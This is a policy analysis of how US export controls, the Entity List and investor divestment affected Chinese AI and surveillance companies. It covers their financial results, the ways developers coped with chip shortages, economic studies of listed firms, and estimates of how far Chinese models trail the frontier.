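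No law prohibited these holdings in 2019, even after BIS put both companies on the Entity List that October. According to The Daily Beast's *The American Money Behind Blacklisted Chinese Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the listing did not drive away American investment.

Some commentators thought investors could hurt surveillance companies more than export controls could. *Silverlake in China* (2023), a teaching case from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, summarises their argument that surveillance equipment uses fairly simple parts, which the companies could buy elsewhere. This is plausible for cameras but less so for the computers that analyse the pictures, since SenseTime said it used 14,000 Nvidia chips. The argument also depends on American money being harder to replace than American parts, which SenseTime's flotation gives reason to doubt.

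### Who sold Hikvision

Hikvision's shares traded in Shenzhen, so investors could sell them at any time. Most of the known sales by American funds came before BIS listed the company in October 2019.

In March, ANI (2019) relayed a Financial Times report that seven funds, including emerging-market funds run by Fidelity and Goldman Sachs, had closed their positions in recent months. In October, *U.S. pension funds took positions in blacklisted Chinese surveillance company* (Herbst-Bayliss and McLaughlin, 2019) reported two more sales. It also cited a count by Copley Fund Research, in which the share of global emerging-market funds holding Hikvision had fallen from 20 per cent in 2018 to 9 per cent.

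| Investor | Action | Size of holding | Did a legal ban come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven funds, including Fidelity's and Goldman Sachs's | Sold by March 2019 | Not reported | No |
| New York State Common Fund | Sold in May 2019 | 2.7 million shares, worth $14.2 million in March | No |
| Artisan Developing World Fund | Sold between the end of March and the end of June 2019 | $66 million in March | No |
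| California teachers' fund (CalSTRS) | Kept its shares; tracking the situation after the listing | 4.35 million shares in June 2018 | No |
| New York teachers' fund | Kept its shares; monitoring the situation after the listing | 81,802 shares in June 2019 | No |
| Florida Retirement System | Kept its shares; consulted its outside managers | 1.8 million shares in June 2019 | No |
| AkademikerPension, Denmark | Announced its sale in November 2020 | 17 million kroner (€2.3 million) | No ban that bound it |
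| Funds tracking MSCI's main indexes | Had to sell after MSCI's decision of December 2020 | Varied | Yes |

It is unclear how much concern about human rights drove the early sales. The New York State Common Fund would not say why it sold, and Artisan did not respond to Reuters. In May 2019, Human Rights Watch named Hikvision in a report on surveillance in Xinjiang. That month, the New York Times also reported that the Trump administration might cut the company off from American technology, which gave investors a good financial reason to sell.

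The fall in Hikvision's share price suggests that investors were reacting to the threatened export controls. Caixin Global's *Overseas Investors Bail Out of Shenzhen-Listed Surveillance Firm* (2019) reports that net sales by investors using the trading link with Hong Kong peaked at 1.3 billion yuan the day after the New York Times report. Over seven trading days, the shares fell 12.2 per cent. This is far more than Berk and van Binsbergen's model predicts from investors' ethical preferences alone, but it makes sense if investors expected Hikvision to lose suppliers. The company also faced new competition from Huawei and Alibaba.

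AkademikerPension gave the clearest ethical reason for divesting. It had first tried to influence Hikvision, which promised it a report in 2019 on human rights and the company's role in Xinjiang. The fund sold when it lost faith that the report would arrive acceptably soon, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Danish pension fund AkademikerPension divests from Chinese surveillance equipment maker* (2020). The fund announced its decision 12 days after President Trump ordered the American securities ban, but as a Danish fund it did not have to follow the ban.

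### How an index can undo a sale

MSCI, which compiles share indexes, added Hikvision to its main emerging-markets index in 2018. Funds that track an index buy shares in its companies in proportion to their weight, without judging each one. This helps explain how American teachers came to own shares in a company that the US government accused of enabling repression.

The New York teachers' fund increased its Hikvision holding from 26,402 shares at the end of 2018 to 81,802 six months later, while several active funds were selling theirs. The fund said it held its shares mainly in portfolios that matched an MSCI index. Its purchases were far too small to absorb the other funds' sales, but they show how shares can move to owners who have made no judgement about the company.

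MSCI removed Hikvision from its main global indexes only after President Trump's securities ban of November 2020. After consulting more than 100 market participants, it announced on 15 December that it would delete the affected companies (MSCI (2020)). MSCI's *Q&A* (2021) lists Hikvision, SMIC and the supercomputer maker Sugon, under its formal name of Dawning, among the affected securities.

S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell had already taken similar steps. China Daily (2020) reported that funds tracking the changed indexes had to sell the companies' shares, and that MSCI would launch parallel indexes that kept the companies. Investors outside the United States could therefore continue to hold the shares.

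The index providers' decisions affected many more investors than any pension fund's sale could have. But the providers were following a law, so their decisions are poor evidence of what voluntary divestment can do.

### Pressure on the companies that supply the technology

Shareholders may have more influence over American exporters than over those exporters' Chinese customers. Nvidia supplied SenseTime's chips, and Qualcomm both supplied it with processors and invested in it. Both American companies have many shareholders and no controlling state owner, so they are much closer to the conditions under which Broccardo and colleagues expect shareholder voting to work.

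In May 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition, the company's face-recognition service. The first asked Amazon to stop selling it to governments unless the board concluded that it did not contribute to human rights violations, and won 2.4 per cent of the vote. The second asked for an independent study of the risks and won 27.5 per cent.

The gap suggests that many shareholders wanted to know more about the risks but would not give up sales. In the model, shareholders with small stakes would vote for any reform that did more good than it cost. Amazon's shareholders may not have believed that Rekognition did that much harm, or the fund managers who vote on behalf of millions of savers may have put profit first. Neither proposal concerned exports to China, but a chip company's shareholders could ask for a similar study of who ends up using its products.

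Shareholder support for social causes has also been higher at other companies. Broccardo and colleagues cite figures showing that 20 per cent of environmental and social proposals won a majority in the 2021 season of American shareholder meetings, up from 3 per cent in 2016. The figures cover all industries and are several years old.

Large public funds can also exclude suppliers. In December 2022, Norway's central bank excluded Cognyte, an Israeli maker of surveillance software, from the sovereign wealth fund it manages because of the risk that the company contributed to serious human rights violations. The bank publishes its exclusions and its reasons, which can influence other investors. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, a large fund's exit can persuade others to follow, but only if some investors already care enough to bear most of the cost of reform.

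### Less scrupulous owners, or new laws?

Berk and van Binsbergen argue that divestment can make a company's behaviour worse. The investors who sell for ethical reasons are probably the ones who care most, so the buyers are likely to press the company less. Supporters of divestment reply that a public sale stigmatises the company, and that stigma can lead to laws that bind the new owners too.

The first argument has limited force for Hikvision because the sellers had little influence to lose. The Chinese state controlled the company, and AkademikerPension had waited for a report throughout its time as a shareholder. Hikvision hired human rights lawyers, but its general manager said they were there to help contest the American blacklisting. The argument is stronger for a company like Nvidia, where an investor who sells gives up a vote that might affect the outcome.

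SenseTime's sales of its own investments show the same problem. It had owned 51 per cent of a joint venture with Leon Technology, which supplied surveillance systems in Xinjiang, and 49 per cent of SenseNets, which left a database of 2.5 million people exposed on the internet. Mac reports that SenseTime sold both stakes after the press revealed its involvement. The publicity clearly affected SenseTime, but the businesses could carry on under other owners.

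The order of events gives the stigma argument some support. In March 2019, Senator Marco Rubio was already calling for Chinese companies to disclose their ties to the security services. After the BuzzFeed News investigation, Senator Jeff Merkley urged American funds to consider divesting, and Representative Tom Suozzi wanted to examine how financial pressure could discourage the abuses. The Entity List additions followed in October, and in 2021 President Biden extended the securities ban to surveillance technology companies.

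But officials were considering export controls on Hikvision before BuzzFeed News published its investigation, and the first securities ban, in 2020, was based on military ties. The lawmakers were also reacting more to news of who still held the shares than to anyone's decision to sell. Journalists and human rights groups had created most of the stigma, and a fund that sells quietly and refuses to explain why, as the New York State Common Fund did, adds very little to it.

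Investors have had few opportunities to use divestment or shareholder pressure against China's frontier developers. The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, so pension funds had no shares to sell. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong only in January 2026. Their shares can now enter indexes and pension portfolios, as Hikvision's did, but a campaign over the spread of powerful models would need a different argument from the one used against Hikvision. The harm is less visible than cameras on the walls of a detention camp, and shareholders would find it harder to agree on what the companies should stop doing.

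## What the measures did to Chinese AI developers

BIS put China's main face-recognition and surveillance companies on the Entity List in October 2019, so several years of their business results are available. The evidence on developers of large language models is much newer. These developers have all faced the chip controls since October 2022, but of the best-known start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu), only Zhipu is on the Entity List.

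### The vision companies after 2019

Megvii at first expected the listing to have a "minimal" direct effect on its business, and Dahua was confident it could easily replace some components, according to AVCJ, a publication on Asian private equity. Both had customers and investors to reassure, so their statements are weak evidence. But a year later, Feng and Xue, in *China's AI unicorns aim to reduce reliance on government surveillance business*, also concluded that the listing had hurt supplies less than people had feared. They thought the companies' bigger problem was their reliance on government orders for cameras in a domestic market that had become saturated. Surveillance made up 53.8 per cent of all uses of AI in China in 2019.

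Three of the companies have published accounts for the whole period. The last full year before the listing was 2018. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

| Company | Revenue 2018 | Revenue 2021 | Revenue 2024 | Net result 2018 | Net result 2021 | Net result 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 49.8 | 81.4 | 92.5 | +11.4 | +16.8 | +12.0 |
| iFlytek | 7.9 | 18.3 | 23.3 | +0.5 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
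| SenseTime | 1.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 | −4.3 |

All three companies grew quickly until 2021. If the listing had cut off parts they could not replace, their sales should have suffered within a year or two, as their stocks ran out. Hikvision had prepared by roughly doubling its inventories during 2019. SenseTime opened a large computing centre in Shanghai in January 2022, more than two years after the listing and nine months before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China.

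Their results worsened after 2021. Hikvision's profit fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2024, and iFlytek's by almost two-thirds, although both still increased their sales. SenseTime's revenue fell in 2022, when its sales of "smart city" systems, mostly to local governments, dropped by about half. It then cut jobs in several rounds. (Its huge loss in 2021 is misleading, because most of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of its early investors' preferred shares. Without such items, the company lost about 1.4 billion yuan that year and 4.7 billion the next.)

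SenseTime has since become mainly a generative AI company. In the first half of 2026, generative AI brought in 2.3 billion of its 2.9 billion yuan in revenue and computer vision only 0.5 billion, according to The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026). The 617 million yuan profit came largely from a rise in the value of SenseTime's stakes in other AI companies that had gone public. On the company's adjusted figures, it still lost 386 million yuan, about a third of its loss a year earlier.

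SenseTime also plans a computing centre in Hong Kong with a capacity of 40,000 petaflops by 2030, which it presents as a step towards self-reliance. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, about what one H100 can perform with 16-bit numbers. If SenseTime's figure refers to 16-bit numbers, the centre would match about 40,000 H100s.

Megvii had the most trouble raising money. It applied to go public in Hong Kong in August 2019, two months before the United States added it to the Entity List, but never did. It applied again in Shanghai in 2021 and withdrew in November 2024. Being on the Entity List probably made the Hong Kong offering harder, but it doesn't explain the failure in Shanghai, where Chinese regulators had become much stricter about unprofitable companies. SenseTime went public despite heavier American restrictions.

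Company valuations are less clear evidence. AVCJ reported that SenseTime was valued at $4.5 billion and Megvii at $4 billion in their latest funding rounds before the listing. Feng and Xue reported $7.5 billion for SenseTime and $4 billion for Megvii a year after it. A private company's valuation is updated only when it raises money, and the two reports may refer to different rounds. SenseTime was worth about $16 billion when it went public in December 2021.

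### Surveillance sales abroad

The Entity List does not restrict these companies' own exports. Hikvision's overseas revenue rose from about 14 billion yuan in 2018 to at least 26 billion in 2024, according to its accounts. The United States could act directly only in its own market. In November 2022, its communications regulator stopped approving new Hikvision and Dahua equipment, which kept new models out of the country but did not block their sale in Brazil or Vietnam.

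In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) counted 201 Chinese and 128 American export deals involving face recognition AI up to 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The researchers found no such pattern in purchases of American AI or of other advanced technologies from China.

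These findings show that China led the trade, but they are weaker evidence of the 2019 listing's effects. The record counts deals regardless of value, and most of the period it covers came before the listing. A better test would compare each listed company's foreign contracts before and after BIS acted with those of Chinese rivals it did not list.

SenseTime (2026) reported that its overseas revenue rose by 127 per cent in the first half of 2026. This figure comes from the company's own press release, and the increase may have little to do with surveillance, since all computer vision accounted for only 17 per cent of SenseTime's revenue.

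### Zhipu after its listing

When BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, the company said the listing would not substantially affect its business. By late March, funds backed by local governments in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had announced investments in Zhipu of about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million). The company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's revenue reached 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). It spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development, up 37 per cent, and its net loss shrank from 2.4 billion to 2.0 billion yuan. Its market value briefly exceeded HK$1 trillion ($128 billion) in June but had fallen by nearly half by late August.

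MiniMax is a rough comparison for Zhipu because it is a similar size, went public in the same month and is not on the Entity List. MiniMax's revenue rose by 283 per cent to $117 million, while Zhipu's rose by 400 per cent to about $140 million. MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled. The two companies sell different products, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Zhipu's Entity List designation, but it shows no sign that Zhipu fell behind. This is unsurprising because the chip controls already applied to both companies.

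### Working with fewer chips

The general shortage of chips has mattered more to developers than the list has. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Developers have responded in several ways, often at the same time.

#### Stockpiling

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began. This gave DeepSeek a cluster that few Chinese start-ups could match. But a stockpile of chips loses value as newer ones come out. A B200 performs about seven times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100, so 10,000 A100s match about 1,400 B200s in raw speed but use far more electricity and space.

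#### More efficient training

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. The company's technical report describes three main ways in which it saved computing power.

It divided much of the model into "experts", small groups of weights, and used only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

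6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If all 671 billion weights had been active for every token, the same training would have taken about 18 times as much computation. That overstates the saving, because the resulting model would probably also have been better.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The small rounding errors this introduces can build up over a long run and spoil the model, so the engineers kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

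The third measure compensated for the H800's slow links to other chips, which Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the American controls of 2022. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 per cent, to manage the traffic over these links, and scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

The first version of the controls allowed sales of the H800, which computed as fast as the H100, until October 2023. V3 is often cited as proof that the controls failed, but it is better evidence of this flaw. DeepSeek also published its methods for improving efficiency, so an American developer could apply them to many more chips.

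In its report on V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had trained with less computation. This is more persuasive than most company statements because a developer has little reason to invent a weakness when presenting its own model.

#### Huawei's chips

To switch to Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers have to replace routines written for Nvidia's CUDA with ones that run well on Huawei's platform, then check that the model still learns in the same way, because small differences in how a chip rounds numbers can affect training. They must also keep thousands of chips running together for weeks. Even Nvidia's chips fail often at this scale. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many such interruptions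 force the whole cluster to go back to the last saved copy and repeat the lost work, so a less reliable chip gets less training done than its advertised speed suggests.

Running a finished model is easier than training one, because a fault on one machine affects only the users it was serving. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips and run into persistent technical problems. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

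Companies' claims about Chinese chips need careful reading for the same reason. The Standard reported in August 2026 that Zhipu said it had tested GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on Chinese-made chips, but testing a model is a much smaller job than training one. Zhipu also says it trained an image model, released in January 2026, entirely on Ascend chips, and iFlytek makes a similar claim for its Spark language models. Both companies are on the Entity List and want customers to believe they can do without American suppliers.

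Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, said the real test would be how well models perform when developers train them entirely on domestic chips, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. He named Zhipu and DeepSeek among the developers working with Huawei to build those systems.

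#### Smaller and later models

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. Two unnamed people told Reuters that it had not done so by 26 November (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them said that American developers' safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new restrictions on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

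With its larger model late, Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. That may be true on some tests, but the delay gives Zhipu an obvious interest in saying so.

The rule on overseas data centres can't have caused the delay so far, because it took effect only a week before the report and gave existing operators a transition period. It might still affect how Zhipu finishes the model.

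Moonshot seems more exposed. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if the company lost all access to overseas computing power. If the schedule depended only on computing power, doubling the time between releases would mean that Moonshot expected to lose about half of the computing power it could use.

*США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian account of the same report, adds that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until around mid-2027. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers, and Reuters' source said that capacity inside China could not replace what the company might lose. Moonshot had also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information.

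Moonshot's forecast is for the worst case, since the November rule still allows smaller rentals without a licence and BIS may approve larger ones. People close to Moonshot may want to persuade officials that the rule is too harsh, or to prepare customers for a delay. But Triolo also told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on data centres abroad than other developers do, so the concern is plausible even if the estimate is rough.

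Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chip makers about training on their processors. The November rule also applies in Europe, but capacity there might still help if BIS were more willing to license a European operator, or if Moonshot could spread smaller jobs over several sites.

#### New addresses

A company can also try to put the restricted work in a different legal entity. SenseTime told investors in 2021 that its Entity List entry covered only its Beijing subsidiary, leaving the rest of the group free to buy ordinary American goods. The affiliates rule would block this workaround if BIS let the rule take effect again, and the headquarters test already blocks it for advanced chips.

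Moving its headquarters abroad can help a Chinese AI developer cope with the measures. The company behind the Manus agent moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Relocating is practical for a small firm that builds on other companies' models, but much harder for a developer like Zhipu, which depends on Chinese state investors and customers.

### Studies of companies under controls

Company results can't show what would have happened without the controls, so economists try to estimate it by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones over the same years, as the New York Fed study did for American suppliers. If revenue grew by 10 per cent at the affected companies and 30 per cent at the others, they attribute the 20-point difference to the controls, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

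*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) applied this method to company accounts. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) looked at research spending, and *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) looked at patents. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule that required licences for certain products with possible military uses in China.

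| Study | Companies under controls | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 companies on the Entity List, 2012 to 2024 | Unlisted Chinese companies in the same industries | Revenue down 58%, staff down 33%, assets down 36%; no significant change in profit or solvency |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and IT firms whose groups BIS listed, 2018 to 2022 | Unlisted firms with similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | No significant change in research spending; assets down 6%, subsidies up 23% |
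| Cao and colleagues | Patenting companies that BIS listed from 2013 to 2019 | Companies in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of products controlled in 2007 | Importers of products that BIS dropped from the draft rule | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3%, sales down 3.4% |

#### Size and survival

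Albertson and colleagues estimated that the fall in listed companies' revenue grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent after five, which is hard to reconcile with Hikvision's growth. One likely reason for the difference is size. The average listed company in their sample had about 640 employees and 700 million yuan in revenue, while Hikvision had more than 70 times that revenue before its listing. A smaller supplier may lack the money to stockpile, redesign its products or wait for a Chinese replacement.

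A listing restricts what a company can buy, so it isn't obvious why its sales fall so far. The researchers suggest that its products may get worse without American parts, customers may avoid a listed supplier, or the company may be unable to fill its orders. Revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing. Companies cut staff more slowly than their sales fell, which suggests that many hoped to recover.

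The study can't show how many companies closed. It covers only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, because the researchers needed several years of accounts, including at least three after the listing. A company that went bankrupt soon after being listed would not be in the sample, and the researchers acknowledge that this partly explains why they found no effect on solvency. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

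#### Research spending

Several studies found that companies' research intensity rose after they were listed. For example, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* estimates a rise of 16.58 per cent in the year after a listing. Research intensity is a ratio, often of research spending to total assets, so it can also rise when a company shrinks.

**Illustration.** Suppose that a company spends 10 million yuan on research and has assets of 100 million, for an intensity of 10 per cent. If its assets fall by 6 per cent and its research budget stays the same, the intensity becomes:

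10 ÷ 94 ≈ 10.6 per cent

The ratio has risen by about 6 per cent although the company is doing no more research than before.

Hayakawa and Yang think this explains the earlier results. The fall in assets they measured would account for only part of an increase as large as 16.58 per cent, and the fall disappeared under a different statistical method. But neither method showed a significant rise in research spending. By contrast, *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports that both research input and patent applications rose at publicly traded companies between 2017 and 2022. Hayakawa and Yang accounted more carefully for which companies BIS tends to list, which matters because those companies were already more productive and received larger subsidies.

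They also found that companies responded differently depending on the licence policy they faced. Those facing case-by-case review built up inventories, probably because they feared a stricter policy later. Those facing a presumption of denial received more government subsidies. Both the inventories and the subsidies could keep research going for a while, which may be why spending didn't fall.

#### Patents

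Cao and colleagues' patent figures suggest that listings did some harm to innovation. The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and these companies worked with fewer Americans on new patents after being listed. The most inventive tenth of companies in each industry declined less than the rest. Losing American collaborators may therefore have harmed innovation as much as losing access to parts.

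The effects spread to other companies. Chinese firms that used technology from the affected fields filed fewer patents, while those that supplied technology to these fields filed slightly more. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that American patent applications in China also fell, by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields compared with unaffected ones.

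Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect for the 2007 rule. BIS had proposed controls on 77 product categories but dropped 18 of them after public comments, so companies that had imported those 18 made an unusually good comparison group. Importers of the controlled products bought far less from the United States and did not fully make up the difference elsewhere. They then filed more patents, including many in unrelated fields.

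But BIS chose which products to drop partly by whether other countries sold them, so companies that used those products may have had less reason to innovate in any case. When the researchers matched companies more closely, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also found a 361 per cent rise in related patents among Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, but this amounts to only 0.07 extra patents per supplier each year.

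The two patent studies may both be right. The 2007 rule cut companies off from particular products but let them buy everything else and work with Americans. A listing covers nearly all American goods and makes foreign partners wary. A company that can't buy one component has good reason to develop it, and can do so more easily if it can still get the tools and advice it needs.

### Other causes

Even in a careful comparison, the effects of Chinese policy can be mistaken for those of American measures. In 2021, Beijing restrained its internet companies, banned most for-profit school tutoring, and passed a privacy law that limited the use of face recognition. These measures affected some AI companies much more than others. iFlytek, for instance, sells a lot of educational technology.

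Demand also weakened. Chinese local governments, which buy much of the country's surveillance equipment, earned 23 per cent less from land sales in 2022 than in 2021, while paying for Covid tests and lockdowns. This seems to explain the sharp fall in SenseTime's smart-city sales in 2022 better than the company's addition to the US Entity List in 2019 does.

Researchers can compare companies within an industry to remove the effects of shocks that hit them all equally. This doesn't fully isolate the effect of a listing, because BIS often lists companies for their work with the police or the military. Such companies depend more on government orders than their unlisted rivals do, so they lose more when governments stop buying. Researchers could then mistake those extra losses for an effect of the listing.

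By contrast, if the state gives a company more subsidies because BIS has listed it, the company's accounts understate the harm, and taxpayers or other companies bear the rest of the cost. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies rose only in the first year, and they doubt that the government can keep paying as the list grows.

Studies of AI developers also lack a good comparison group. Since October 2022, even Chinese companies that BIS has not listed have been unable to buy the best chips freely. Comparing them with listed companies measures only the extra effect of a listing and misses the shortage that both groups share. This comparison can't show how the controls affected DeepSeek and Moonshot, which BIS has not listed. Estimating what they have lost would require comparing them with a similar Chinese developer that has free access to Nvidia's chips, and none exists.

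## How far the measures limit the spread of frontier capabilities

Chip controls can only delay the spread of a capability. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computing power, so a restricted developer eventually gets there with the chips it has. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the delay.

### The delay formula

Suppose that a leading developer trains a model today, and that a restricted developer has only 1/k of its computing power. If better methods and data cut the computing power needed for that capability by a factor g every year, the restricted developer has to wait until the total cut reaches k. After t years the cut is gᵗ, so:

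gᵗ = k, which gives t = ln k ÷ ln g

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect", in which cheaper training lets more developers afford a given level of performance. The same improvements also have a "performance effect", because they let the leader do more with its larger budget. By the time a restricted developer reaches a given level of performance, the leader has usually surpassed it.

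A k of 10 is a reasonable starting point. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The value of g is much less certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a factor of 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites estimates of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about 3 from a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues.

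In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. They estimated how much extra computing power alone improves a model by studying families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods and data, which they estimated at a factor of 6. But they had only three suitable families, all from Meta's Llama series, and the estimate ranged from 1 to 50.

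The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. For each level of capability, its author tracked the models that had reached it with the least computing power. The computing power needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or 60 by a weighted average. This method fits the question here most closely because it follows developers who are catching up. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that each such trend line depends on a handful of models. Its best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

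The restricted developer can also add chips while it waits. If its computing power grows by a factor h every year, the delay becomes:

t = ln k ÷ (ln g + ln h)

For a k of 10, the delays in years are:

| Yearly fall in computing power needed (g) | Own computing power fixed | Doubles every year | Quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
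| 16 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the leader's computing power grows just as fast, k stays at 10 and each new capability arrives after the same delay. If it grows faster, k rises and later capabilities take longer to arrive.

#### What particular leaks are worth

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of k, moderate changes in China's computing power shift it by only weeks or months. The estimates of chip sales, smuggling and renting make this concrete, taking China's total as 1.7 million H100s and its computing power as otherwise fixed:

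| Change in China's computing power | Effect at g = 3 | Effect at g = 6 | Effect at g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 879,000 approved chips arrive (up by about half) | 4.4 months shorter | 2.7 months shorter | 1.8 months shorter |
| Developers lose all rented capacity abroad (down 24 per cent) | 3.0 months longer | 1.8 months longer | 1.2 months longer |
| Smugglers bring in the median estimate for 2024 (up 8 per cent) | 0.8 months shorter | 0.5 months shorter | 0.3 months shorter |

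These figures are based on the assumption that every developer gains or loses in proportion, but the effects are uneven. A company such as Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, could lose far more time than average.

#### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats g as one number that applies to everybody on the same day. Several things make it less tidy:

- Some improvements help more at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older one. As Epoch AI reports, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer with few chips would gain less from such an idea than the leader does. The experiments were tiny, though, and the paper extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude.
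- Leaders keep some methods secret, but not for long. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months.
- Finding better methods itself takes chips. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, according to Epoch AI, so a shortage may slow a developer's own improvements as well as its training.
- A restricted developer that learns a new method the day it appears must still spend perhaps three months on a training run.
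- Leaders can run more copies of their best models to help with research, which could widen the gap even if k stayed the same.

All of these tend to make the delay longer than the formula gives, though secrecy may add only a few months.

### The gaps that testers have measured

Even so, the measured gaps are short. Epoch AI has compared American with Chinese models, and closed with open-weight ones, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks by the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The second comparison is also largely about China, because the leading open models in the year to February 2026 all came from Chinese companies (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*).

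The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results.

| Tester | Models that trail | What it measured | Gap |
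|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General capability | 7 months on average; between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General capability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
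| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected companies.

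AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up on cybersecurity. Epoch AI's figure from October 2026 comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

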